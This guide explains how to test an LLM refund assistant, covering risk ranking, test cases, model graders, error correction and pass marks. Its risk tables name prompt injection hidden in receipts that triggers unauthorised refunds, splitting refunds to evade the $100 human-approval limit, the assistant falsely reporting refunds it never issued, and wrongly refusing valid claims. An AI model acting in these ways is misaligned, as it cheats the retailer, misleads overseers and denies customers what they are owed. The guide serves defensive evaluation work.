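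Suppose an employee who answers the phones remembers a customer whose kettle gave off sparks. The refund instructions ask for a video of the fault, so the assistant would tell this customer to switch the kettle on again, a failure the developers had not thought of.

The rail operator is an illustration, so there is no evidence yet that the full process finds more failures than a few conversations would. A small retailer could start by phoning ten customers whose refunds went wrong and spending an afternoon with the staff who approve larger refunds.

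### The refund assistant's risk table

The retailer now has to rank its candidate failures. It can use a distinction from *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems, which subtracts the expected cost of failures that have a price and sets separate limits for harms that cannot be priced.

The retailer similarly treats four failures as hard gates, meaning a single case of any of them blocks release. It ranks the others by multiplying a guess at the number of cases a month by the typical loss, whoever bears it. All the figures are invented, and test results should replace them.

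| Rank | Failure | Why it ranks here | Hard gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pays a refund the policy rules out, because of instructions typed in or hidden in a receipt | Anyone who finds the trick can repeat it, up to $100 at a time | Yes |
| 2 | Gives a customer someone else's name, address or orders | The retailer cannot take the information back | Yes |
| 3 | Tells a customer to use a product that may injure them | Physical harm | Yes |
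| 4 | Gets round the $100 limit, for example by splitting a $300 refund into three | Removes the only human check | Yes |
| 5 | Misstates the refund policy, and the customer acts on it | 60 cases × $40 = $2,400 a month | No |
| 6 | Turns away a valid claim without offering a person to talk to | 40 cases × $40 = $1,600 a month | No |
| 7 | Pays a refund the policy rules out, with no trickery involved | 40 cases × $30 = $1,200 a month | No |
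| 8 | Reports a refund that it has not issued | 20 cases × $10 of staff time = $200 a month | No |

The last four failures get pass marks instead of gates. A retailer that counted only its own losses would rank the seventh failure first among these and ignore the fifth and sixth, which cost it nothing directly. Bias has no row because it would show up as a higher rate of some other failure. The retailer should therefore compare results for customers who write in English and in Spanish, especially on valid claims.

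The retailer can put a price on a fraudulent refund, but preventing these refunds is still a hard gate because the attacker decides how many there will be. The retailer can't rely on the model to pass this gate, since no model rejects every hidden instruction. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend that ordinary software check a requested action before carrying it out. Here, the software can confirm that the order belongs to the customer, is still within the deadline and has not already been refunded. Neither the software nor an employee reading the same message can tell whether the kettle arrived broken.

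Now suppose the retailer requires an employee to approve every refund. The order changes:

| New rank | Failure | Old rank | Hard gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives a customer someone else's details | 2 | Yes |
| 2 | Tells a customer to use a dangerous product | 3 | Yes |
| 3 | Pays any refund without approval | 4 | Yes |
| 4 | Misstates the refund policy | 5 | No |
| 5 | Turns away a valid claim | 6 | No |
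| 6 | Reports a refund that it has not issued | 8 | No |
| 7 | Recommends a refund because of typed or hidden instructions | 1 | No |
| 8 | Recommends a refund the policy rules out, with no trickery | 7 | No |

Employee approval helps only with payments. The employee never sees the conversations in which the assistant misstates a deadline or turns someone away, so those failures remain as common as before. False reports of refunds may become more common, because each payment now has to wait and the assistant may announce a refund before the employee approves it.

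The new order also assumes that employees check each refund request before approving it. If a quarter of conversations end in a refund request, they have 5,000 to check a month, or about 230 every working day. At one minute each, that takes nearly four hours a day, and IMDA warns that high volumes lead to lapses even with a person in charge. If employees see only the assistant's summary, the hidden text in the receipt may have shaped it, and prompt injection should go back to the top of the table as a hard gate.

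## Building test cases and grading the answers

The retailer has a ranked list of failures and now needs test cases to check for them. Each case needs a customer's message, the order and documents the assistant will see, and a way to tell whether the response is acceptable. Good cases are hard to get. According to AI Verify Foundation, finding or generating relevant test data was a problem in 13 of the 17 use cases in the Global AI Assurance Pilot. No other difficulty affected more than five.

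### Four sources of test cases

Public benchmarks are the cheapest source of test cases. Testers in the pilot used them for general problems such as toxic content, but not to check answers drawn from a company's own documents. The retailer could use a public set of abusive messages to check that its assistant stays polite. But no public benchmark contains the retailer's return deadlines, so a high score would not be evidence that the assistant avoids most of the failures in the risk table. The model may also have been trained on the benchmark questions.

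Past records are more realistic. The retailer has last year's refund emails and its staff's decision on each one, but those decisions followed last year's policy, and some were mistakes or favours. If an employee refunded a late return out of kindness, and the testers mark that as the right answer, an assistant that applies the policy correctly will fail. Someone therefore has to relabel the records, as Changi General Hospital in Singapore had to do with its patient records during the pilot. They also have to remove personal details.

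A person or a model makes up synthetic cases, usually from a few real examples or from the policy documents. For a road-safety chatbot in the pilot, the testing firm Verify AI had a model write questions from the document the chatbot used. This is quick, but a question written from a passage tends to reuse the passage's words, which makes the document search look better than it is. A model might write "What is the refund procedure for items damaged in transit?" where a customer would write "kettle bust want money back". An expected answer taken from an outdated policy page will also be outdated.

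Synthetic cases are still the best way to cover situations that the records lack. IMDA reports that the testing firm Resaro tested an anti-money-laundering assistant with 200 English samples, 100 Mandarin samples and 100 samples with deliberate flaws, such as missing values and inconsistent numbers. The retailer could similarly write cases with missing order numbers and mistyped dates. KnowOrNot, an open-source tool from Singapore's government technology agency, removes information from a document collection one piece at a time and checks whether the model still tries to answer. The retailer could remove the rule on opened headphones, for example, and check whether the refund assistant declines to answer or makes up a rule.

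Live logs record what customers type, but they don't exist until the application has users, and many applications don't keep enough detail to reconstruct what happened. Logs also don't include correct answers. If the retailer picks only conversations that led to complaints, it will find many failures but greatly overestimate how common they are.

Test cases from any source have to run with the rest of the application in place. The Singapore AI Safety Institute advises evaluators to reproduce the real tools, filters and conversation history while keeping the tests away from live systems. For the retailer, that means a copy of the order database containing an invented kettle order, and a payment tool that moves no money.

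### Checking synthetic cases against real ones

The institute recommends having experts review synthetic cases and comparing the cases with real user logs, the language of the field and known edge cases. The retailer can start by mixing 50 real messages with 50 synthetic ones and asking its refunds team to pick out the fakes. If the team succeeds, the retailer can ask what gave the fakes away. The signs will probably be perfect spelling, a single question per message, and an order number in every message.

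Next, the retailer compares how often each topic appears in the real and synthetic messages. If missing parcels account for 30% of real messages but 5% of synthetic ones, the retailer should add more synthetic cases about them or give the existing ones more weight.

Synthetic cases can look realistic but still be too easy. Running real cases through the assistant as well can reveal this. Suppose the assistant fails 8% of several hundred real cases but only 2% of synthetic cases on the same topics. The retailer should not report 2% as its failure rate. It should read the real failures and use them to write harder synthetic cases.

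### Grading one refund answer by hand

The simplest grader is a rule that checks for an exact match. It works well for questions with few possible answers, such as whether the payment log shows a $40 refund on the right order. The Singapore AI Safety Institute also recommends checking that what an agent reports matches what it did. A short program can do this for the refund assistant by looking for a payment whenever the assistant says it made one.

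Exact matching does not work for ordinary prose, because there are too many ways to write a good answer. Some older metrics, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count the words or phrases that an answer shares with a reference answer. They penalise "couch" when the reference has "sofa". They also give a high score to an answer with "14 days" in place of "30 days", because all the other words match.

For longer answers, IMDA suggests splitting the text into separate claims and checking each one. Suppose a customer's kettle arrives broken, and the assistant replies:

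> Sorry about your kettle! You can have a full refund if you report the damage within 14 days of delivery. Please upload your receipt. We'll pay the return postage, and the money will reach your card within five working days of approval.

The refunds team has written a reference answer with six claims:

| Reference answer | Assistant's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The customer can have a full refund | Same | Right |
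| The customer must report the damage within 30 days | Within 14 days | Wrong |
| The customer must upload the receipt | Same | Right |
| The retailer pays return postage | Same | Right |
| The money arrives within five working days of approval | Same | Right |
| The customer can choose a replacement instead | Not mentioned | Missing |

Precision is the share of the assistant's claims that are accurate. Four of its five claims were accurate, so its precision is 4/5, or 80%. Completeness, also called recall, is the number of accurate claims divided by the number of claims in the reference answer. The reference answer has six claims, so completeness is 4/6, or 67%.

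IMDA notes that a question-answering application may reasonably put precision first, because users can ask again if an answer is incomplete. But that only works for customers who know what to ask, and someone who has never heard of the replacement option won't ask about it.

The percentages also don't measure how serious the mistake is. A customer whose kettle came 20 days ago would read this answer and give up on a valid claim. If the assistant had left out the deadline, its precision would have risen to 100% and its completeness would have stayed at 67%. The retailer should therefore mark the deadline as essential and fail any answer that gets it wrong or omits it.

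### Grading without a reference answer

Writing reference answers takes time, and the retailer won't have one for every message. It can still check the model's answer for grounding, also called faithfulness, which means that the documents support each claim in the answer.

AI Verify Foundation warns that tools use "faithfulness" to mean two different things. Some check that the documents back up each claim, while others only check that the documents don't contradict it. Suppose the assistant adds that customers can return the kettle to any of the retailer's shops, but the policy never mentions shops. That claim passes only the looser check. A refund assistant needs the stricter one, because customers will act on what it tells them.

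An answer can also be grounded in a retrieved document and still be wrong, because the document is last year's policy. The retailer therefore needs a component test of the document search, in which somebody lists the passages that the search should return for each question. It can then calculate precision and completeness for passages in the same way as for claims. IMDA suggests starting with completeness, since models tend to be good at ignoring irrelevant passages but can't use a passage they never received. If a synthetic question was generated from a particular passage, that passage can serve as the reference, unless another document also answers the question.

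### Model graders and their biases

Employees can check a few hundred answers this way, but not every answer after every change to the assistant. Most deployers therefore use a second model as a grader. It gets the question, the answer and the criteria, and returns a verdict. In the pilot, at least 13 of the 17 use cases involved model graders, and at least 13 involved human reviewers.

Model graders can be far too lenient. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) had models check feedback on 366 incorrect programs by high-school students. Even the best graders, which recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback, caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. But leniency varies by model. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests models on human rights, three of four model graders missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers, while the fourth, ChatGPT, did the opposite.

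*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a lenient grader can look accurate if most of the answers it grades are correct. When 96% of answers are correct, a grader that passes everything is right 96% of the time but never finds a failure.

An answer's style also affects its grade. Some studies find that model graders prefer longer answers. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the graders did, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. Length also affects how wordy graders think an answer is. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), model graders' ratings of wordiness had a correlation of 0.87 with answer length, against 0.44 for human raters, though this doesn't show that the graders liked long answers.

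Many older graders also favoured an answer because of its position, but newer ones seldom do. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) had seven model graders choose the better answer in each pair. The five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, hardly ever changed their choice when the two answers swapped places.

They also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted verdict instead of writing text, and cost about a thirty-seventh as much. These were more biased than the 2026 graders, although both kinds failed on the same prompts. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. This is a concern for grading customer-service replies, which are full of apologies. The models were comparing two answers, though, and a pass-or-fail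 verdict on one answer may be more or less sensitive to tone. The retailer can test this by adding or removing apologies in answers its staff have already graded, then running the grader again.

Graders may also favour answers from their own model. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found this in models that judge answers about images and text. PwC considered it a risk but had not seen it in its own work. If the refund assistant runs on Claude, choosing a grader from another supplier is an easy precaution.

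Adding more graders helps less than expected. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found that taking a majority vote of five verdicts from the same small model raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the model kept making the same mistakes. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have with independent errors. The retailer would do better to spend the money on human labels.

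Yang and colleagues also point out that a score can change when the grader changes, even if the answers stay the same. A retailer that upgrades its grader should run the old and new versions on the same labelled answers before comparing this month's results with last month's.

### Correcting the failure rate

To calibrate a grader, people label a sample of answers without seeing its verdicts, and the retailer then compares the labels with the verdicts. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the grader flags. Specificity is the share of acceptable answers that it passes. If the retailer's grader flags 32 of 40 failures and passes 97 of 100 acceptable answers, its sensitivity is 0.80 and its specificity is 0.97. Some papers treat a correct answer as the positive result, which swaps the two terms.

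The retailer then runs the grader on a much larger set, and it flags 6% of the answers. Some of these are real failures that the grader caught, and the rest are acceptable answers that it flagged by mistake:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true failure rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true failure rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true failure rate gives:

flagged rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true failure rate + (1 − specificity)

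Rearranging gives the correction:

true failure rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model graders. For the retailer it comes to (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.77, or about 3.9%. For every 1,000 answers, that means:

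| | Real failures | Acceptable answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 31 | 29 | 60 |
| Passed | 8 | 932 | 940 |
| Total | 39 | 961 | 1,000 |

The grader wrongly flags only 3% of acceptable answers, but acceptable answers outnumber failures by about 25 to 1, so nearly half of its flags are false.

The correction fixes the overall rate but doesn't identify which 29 flags are false or which eight failures the grader missed. For the hard gates, an employee still has to read every flagged answer, and ideally some that passed.

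### When the correction is unreliable

The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is zero for a grader that guesses at random. When this divisor is close to zero, small errors in the other numbers become large errors in the result. The graders in *Beyond Consensus* caught under 25% of bad answers and passed over 96% of good ones. Their divisor could therefore be about 0.2, which would multiply any error in the numerator by about five.

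The retailer's grader is much better than that, but the estimate is still uncertain because real failures are rare. If the specificity were 0.95 instead of 0.97, the true failure rate would be 1.3%, and if it were 0.99, the rate would be 6.3%. A sample of 100 acceptable answers is too small to rule out either. Below 0.94 the formula gives a negative failure rate, an obvious sign of an error. Grading more answers automatically wouldn't reduce the uncertainty, which comes from the human-labelled sample.

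Finding the 40 failures is also a problem, because at a failure rate of 3.9%, employees would have to read about 1,000 answers. The retailer could instead create failures, for example by changing the deadline in good answers. The formula accounts for a calibration sample with an unusually high share of failures, but if the invented failures are more obvious than real ones, the grader will seem more sensitive than it is.

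Error rates measured on one application may not hold for another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. The model's sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968, close to the retailer's figures. The calibration sample contained no pairs in which humans had written both comments, so applying the correction to those pairs required assuming that the same error rates held, which the paper calls plausible but untested.

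In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions, where Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The grader, Mistral Large, was much worse at judging Gemma's answers, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' results with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded any advantage for Gemma. If the retailer replaces the model behind its assistant, it should recalibrate the grader on the new model's answers.

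This assumes that the human labels are right. Yang and colleagues measured agreement between human raters with kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was only 0.562 on one set of technical-support answers. If two members of the refunds team disagree about what counts as turning a customer away, they should settle the criterion before calibrating anything.

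Sometimes it is better to use the human labels alone than to correct the grader's verdicts. In Lee and colleagues' tests on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's preferences between model answers, human labels alone gave a more precise estimate than the corrected verdicts of any of seven graders. On an easier benchmark, the corrected grader did better. By their formula, human labels alone would be more precise for the retailer. With the same number of human labels from a random sample, the corrected estimate would have a margin of error about a quarter wider than an estimate from counting the failures that people found.

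Fiedler prefers PPI++, a method that starts from the human-labelled failure rate and adjusts it using the grader's verdicts, relying on them less when the grader is poor. In the biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points, roughly three times the true lead. So for the retailer, a model grader is probably most useful for finding answers that employees should read and for quickly checking whether a change has made the assistant worse.

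### Why the final answer is not enough

Changi General Hospital had an application that summarised reports on colonoscopies and tissue samples. It extracted eight key facts, such as the number and size of polyps, and recommended follow-up according to a US medical guideline. The hospital had been grading the summaries with an off-the-shelf quality score. It wanted a method reliable enough that people would not have to review every case.

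According to AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025), the consultancy SoftServe tested the application on about 100 anonymised reports for which experts had supplied the correct facts and recommendations. The output test compared the application's final recommendation with the experts' answer. SoftServe also added two checks inside the application, neither of which needed a model grader. It compared the extracted facts with the experts' facts, and it wrote the guideline's decision tree as a Python program to see which recommendation those facts should lead to.

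Sometimes the recommendation was right although the facts were wrong. Several criteria can lead to the same recommendation, so one misread fact may make no difference for a particular patient. An output test would pass that case, and the same mistake could then change the advice for someone else. The combination of results also helps to locate the fault:

| Extracted facts | Recommendation | Likely fault |
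|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | The model misapplied the guideline |
| Wrong | Wrong, but follows from those facts | The model misread the report |
| Wrong | Right | The model misread the report, and this patient was lucky |

The checks were also imperfect, because the Python program didn't cover some unusual cases. The hospital and SoftServe kept the scores confidential, so there is no public figure for how often the application was right by luck. They spent about 30 hours on the work, but thought 100 reports were too few to capture how much such documents vary.

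A general quality score may give every fact equal weight. In the hospital's case, a summary that includes seven of the eight facts would then get 88%, whether it left out a minor detail or the number of polyps. AI Verify Foundation gives the polyp count as an example of a "deal-breaker" whose absence can invalidate the whole score. The remedy, as with the refund deadline, is to fail any summary that lacks an essential fact. Medical experts decide which facts are essential.

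The refund assistant can be right by luck in the same way. Suppose it misreads a delivery date of June 12 as June 2, and the customer reports the damage on June 20. The report is within the 30-day limit counting from either date, so the assistant correctly approves the refund. If the customer had reported the damage on July 5, the assistant would have counted 33 days instead of 23 and rejected a valid claim. A component test that compares the date the assistant used with the order record would catch the error in both cases.

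The retailer still needs output tests, because parts that work separately can fail together. The search may find the right passage and the model may write a good answer, but the output filter may then block the answer because it contains the customer's own address. Running the same cases with and without the filter would show this.

Component tests need records of the application's intermediate steps, and in four of the pilot's use cases those records were not detailed enough. The retailer already plans to log retrieved passages and tool calls in case a customer disputes an answer, so it can use the same logs for testing.

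## How many tests are enough and what counts as a pass

The retailer asks its assistant 50 policy questions and gets 50 correct answers. That is a good sign, but the assistant could still be wrong for more than one customer in twenty.

### What a clean result shows

Let p be the true failure rate, the share of all such questions that the assistant would get wrong. A single test passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Fifty tests would all pass only 0.5% of the time if p were 10%, but 36% of the time if p were 2%, so 50 passes out of 50 let the retailer rule out a 10% failure rate but not a 2% one.

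Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%. The highest rate that remains plausible is the one at which a clean result would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model passes all 50 tests, the upper limit on its failure rate is 5.8% at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of tests, a shortcut known as the rule of three, gives nearly the same answer.

| Tests, all passed | Highest plausible failure rate | Conversations a month, out of 20,000 |
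|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 1,900 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 1,160 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 590 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 60 |

IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, partly to keep the sets small enough for people to review. AI Verify Foundation reports that most testers in the Global AI Assurance Pilot used a few hundred cases. Sets of this size are fine for finding common failures. If the assistant gets 10% of questions wrong, a tester using 30 prompts has a 96% chance of seeing at least one failure.

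But these minimums can't show that a failure is rare. In its risk table, the retailer guessed that the assistant would misstate the policy 60 times a month, at a cost of $2,400. After 200 tests without a failure, the assistant could still be misstating it 300 times a month, at a cost of $12,000. The retailer would need about 1,000 tests without a failure to support its guess.

Public safety benchmarks can also miss rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model producing harmful output once per thousand prompts would have a 73% chance of a perfect score on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts. Getting that chance below 5% takes more than 2,995 prompts, and the largest benchmark in the paper's comparison had 2,100.

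All these figures assume that the grader misses no failures, that the tests are independent and that they resemble real use.

### The 10,000-prompt error

In a guest article in the pilot report, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI states that it takes about 10,000 prompts per risk category to be 99.99% confident of catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. IMDA repeats the figure in a footnote to its Starter Kit, but the test actually needs about nine times as many prompts.

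At a failure rate of 0.01%, each prompt passes with probability 0.9999. The chance of seeing at least one failure in 10,000 prompts is therefore:

1 − 0.9999^10,000 = 1 − 0.368 = 63%

To find the number of prompts for a given level of confidence, solve the same equation for n:

n = log(1 − confidence) / log(1 − failure rate)

| Confidence of seeing at least one failure | Calculation | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
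| 95% | log(0.05) / log(0.9999) | 29,956 |
| 99.99% | log(0.0001) / log(0.9999) | 92,099 |

The mistake probably came from dividing 1 by 0.0001, which gives 10,000, the number of prompts that produces one failure on average. Some runs of 10,000 will have two or three failures, and 37% will have none. With 10,000 prompts, a tester can be 99.99% confident of catching a failure only if the failure rate is about 0.09% or higher.

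Both documents used the figure to argue that brute-force testing is impractical for rare failures, and the correct figure strengthens their argument. For the retailer, a failure rate of 0.01% means two failed conversations a month. It could tolerate two wrong deadlines a month but not two leaked addresses. Because it can't feasibly run 92,000 tests to look for such leaks, it has to restrict which records the assistant can open.

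Researchers are working on ways to measure rare failures with fewer runs. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that 2,000 runs of a model typically produce no failures, which isn't enough to determine the failure rate. Its method makes a fine-tuned model fail more often by reversing the change that fine-tuning made to the model's output scores, then uses the results to estimate the original rate. The method is of little use to a retailer that rents a model through an interface and can't alter those scores.

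### When some tests fail

Suppose one of the 50 answers is wrong. The observed failure rate is 2%, and the textbook margin of error, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives a range from −1.9% to 5.9%. A failure rate can't be negative, and the upper end is too low. With no failures, the formula gives a margin of zero, which wrongly implies that 50 tests are enough to prove the assistant never fails.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns against this kind of formula for sets of fewer than a few hundred cases, because it usually makes the error bars much too small. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the formula for large samples. The Wilson interval is a better choice, and most statistics packages include it. For one failure in 50, it gives a range of 0.4% to 10.5%.

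*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) checked how often various intervals contained the true rate. A standard 95% interval contained it only 72% of the time with 15 pass-or-fail cases and 91% of the time with 100. The Wilson interval contained it 94% to 96% of the time throughout. On data from real evaluations, the standard interval did better, at 86% with 15 cases, but the Wilson interval still outperformed it and is no harder to use.

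The retailer also has to decide how many failures to allow. Say it wants to be 95% confident that the assistant misstates the policy in less than 1% of answers. The smallest test that can show this is 299 cases with no failures. But an assistant with a true failure rate of 0.2%, five times better than required, would pass that test only 55% of the time. A larger test can allow a few failures and still rule out a rate of 1%:

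| Cases | Failures allowed | Chance that an assistant with a 0.2% failure rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 55% |
| 773 | 3 | 93% |

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems under the conditions they will work in, recommends calculating the number of cases this way before testing. A deployer that skips the calculation may reject a good application because of one unlucky answer or, more likely, decide afterwards that the answer shouldn't count.

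### Repeated runs and reworded prompts

Deployers who run 50 prompts four times each can report 200 results without the expense of 200 test cases, but those results are less informative than 200 separate tests. If the assistant relies on an outdated page about headphones, it will get the headphones question wrong on all four runs, and the repeats won't show whether the page about shoes is outdated too.

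The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the results for the same prompt are, from 0 (no more alike than results for different prompts) to 1 (always the same). With n prompts and R runs of each, the results are worth roughly this many independent tests:

nR / (1 + (R − 1)ρ)

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 on a coding benchmark. At those values, the retailer's 200 results would be equivalent to between 52 and 72 independent tests, and even unlimited repeats would be equivalent to no more than 85. The refund assistant will have its own correlation, but finding no failures in 50 prompts run four times each still allows for a failure rate much closer to 5.8% than to 1.5%.

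*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern when it tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people can solve, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its four tries at each prompt had been independent, it would have been right on all four for about 91.5% of prompts. It was actually right on all four for 97.5%, because it got nearly every prompt either always right or always wrong.

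The benchmark's main purpose was to measure consistency. The prompts come in 136 families of four similar versions, and a model passes a family only if it answers each version correctly on all four tries, for 16 correct answers in total. The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% on this stricter measure. Claude Haiku 5.5, the model the retailer is considering, fell from 84% to 42%.

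Those rates don't apply to refunds, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model had failed during development, and they tested the models without tools or standing instructions. The kinds of mistakes they found are more useful to the retailer than the rates. About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading images, and Haiku 5.5 did far worse on prompts with images than on text alone. An assistant that reads photographed receipts needs to be tested on crumpled, badly lit ones.

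Rewording a prompt seems to add more information than repeating it. Among the top 12 models, the correlation between results for different versions within a family was only 0.09 to 0.20, so 50 families of four versions would give about as much information as 125 to 157 independent tests. But that number depends on how much the versions differ. Kelly and colleagues changed names, layouts and the order of clauses, sometimes in ways that changed the answer. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) found clusters of similar prompts in every benchmark it examined, and warns that near-duplicates add little beyond the first prompt in a cluster. The retailer should change the product, the dates and the reason for the return, since swapping "refund" for "money back" probably won't add much information.

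Repeating tests is still worthwhile for catching failures that appear only on some tries. In *Humanity's First Exam*, about half of the lost marks on the strict measure came from prompts that a model got right on some tries and wrong on others. When there isn't enough money to repeat everything, IMDA suggests running the full set once and repeating a smaller group, such as the prompts that produced borderline answers.

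### From the test set to real use

A good test set contains plenty of hard cases, so its failure rate is usually higher than the rate customers will experience. To estimate the rate in use, the retailer can weight each type of case by how often it occurs, an approach that *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* sets out for existing test sets. The shares can come from last year's refund emails and later from live conversations. In this example the figures are invented:

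| Type of question | Failures in testing | Share of real questions | Contribution to failure rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return deadlines | 1 of 100 | 70% | 0.70% |
| Damaged goods | 3 of 100 | 25% | 0.75% |
| Part-refunds on discounted bundles | 14 of 100 | 5% | 0.70% |
| Total | 18 of 300 (6%) | 100% | 2.15% |

The unweighted 6% would mean 1,200 failures in 20,000 conversations, and the weighted rate means 430. The weighted figure is closer to the truth, but it depends heavily on the deadline questions, which count for 70% of the total. The retailer saw only one failure on those questions, and the Wilson interval for their failure rate runs from 0.2% to 5.4%. Extra test cases on deadlines would therefore improve the estimate most, even though the assistant does worse on bundles.

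The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) in February 2026 as AI 800-3. This statistical guidance relies on a distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, which testers often report as one number. Benchmark accuracy is how well a system does on the exact questions in the test set, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all questions of that kind. The retailer needs generalized accuracy to decide on release because customers won't type its 300 test questions word for word.

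Estimates of benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy may be almost the same, but generalized accuracy has a wider range of uncertainty because another 300 questions might have been easier or harder. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guidance, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A margin of error calculated around the average score from the spread of scores across questions is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy.

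The guidance recommends considering a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, this assumes that a system's chance p of answering correctly depends on its ability and the question's difficulty:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

The method estimates both from the data and treats the difficulties as a random sample from a wider population. Keller and colleagues tried it on 22 models and three benchmarks. It gave narrower ranges than simple averages did, but it requires more assumptions. A retailer with one application and a few hundred cases can reasonably use the Wilson interval instead.

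The same analysis splits the variation in results into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. According to NIST, a group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems. On one set, about tables of penguins, they were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On the other, about logical fallacies, their results differed less between questions but were less consistent on the same question. The retailer can look for these patterns without any modelling. If the assistant always gets the same questions wrong, the cause is probably a document or an instruction. If it gets the same question right on some runs and wrong on others, IMDA suggests tightening the instructions or lowering the temperature, though Haiku 5.5 doesn't allow the temperature to be lowered.

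### Comparing two versions

To find out whether a change to the assistant's instructions makes it better, the retailer should run the old and new versions on the same cases and look at the cases where the results differ. Cases that both versions pass, or both fail, don't show which is better.

Suppose the old version fails 12 of 200 cases and the new one fails 6. Those totals can arise in different ways:

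| | Fixed by the new version | Broken by the new version | Chance of a split at least this uneven if neither is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result A | 6 | 0 | 3% |
| Result B | 8 | 2 | 11% |

If neither version were better, each changed case would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. Six tosses all land the same way 3% of the time, so result A is decent evidence of an improvement. Result B is weaker, and it includes two new failures that somebody should read before release. (Statisticians call this comparison McNemar's test.)

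Some cases would change between two runs of the old version, because the model's answers vary. If the retailer compares two such runs, the comparison shows how many changes to expect from chance alone.

### Setting the pass mark

IMDA advises organisations to set pass marks before testing, so that they have to think about which failures they could accept and can't change the marks after seeing the results. There are two kinds of pass mark.

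A hard gate allows no failures. IMDA recommends one for illegal content and for high-stakes subjects such as self-harm, and a regulation may also set an absolute pass mark. Passing a gate shows that the developer has dealt with the known cases in the test set, but the application may still fail on others. A gate also needs a minimum number of tests, because otherwise developers could pass more easily by running fewer. If the retailer made 20 attempts to extract a customer's address and none succeeded, the leak rate could still be as high as 14%.

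For other failures, IMDA suggests a comparison with something that already exists. For the refund assistant, the natural comparison is human performance. The retailer can mix last year's staff replies with the assistant's answers and have people grade them without knowing which are which. If staff misstated the policy in 1% of replies, the assistant can misstate it in at most 1% and still pass. This is fair to customers, but an assistant's mistakes may be more alike than a team's, because an obsolete page can lead it to mislead everyone who asks about a deadline, not just the customers of one employee who misremembers it.

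An upgraded application should be at least as safe as the version it replaces, so the earlier version's score can serve as the pass mark. However, safety could still decline gradually over several upgrades. A test of 200 cases can easily miss a drop of one percentage point, and five such drops add up to five points. The retailer should therefore also hold each new version to the original pass mark.

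The third comparison is with the base model, meaning the foundation model without the retailer's instructions, documents and filters. It shows whether building the application has weakened the model's safeguards, for example against abusive content. The retailer can't use it to set a pass mark for refund answers, because the base model doesn't have access to the retailer's policy.

When there is nothing to compare the results with, IMDA allows a pass mark based on a quick sample test. The retailer should then use different cases for the real test, because otherwise the pass mark is just the score the assistant already got on those cases.

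### Why Litmus allows 80 unsafe answers

GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, offers public agencies a testing service called Litmus. It sends an application 1,600 prompts meant to provoke unsafe or embarrassing answers on security, specialised advice, undesirable content and politics. By default, an application passes if at least 95% of its answers are safe, so it can give 80 unsafe answers and still pass. Agencies can change this threshold.

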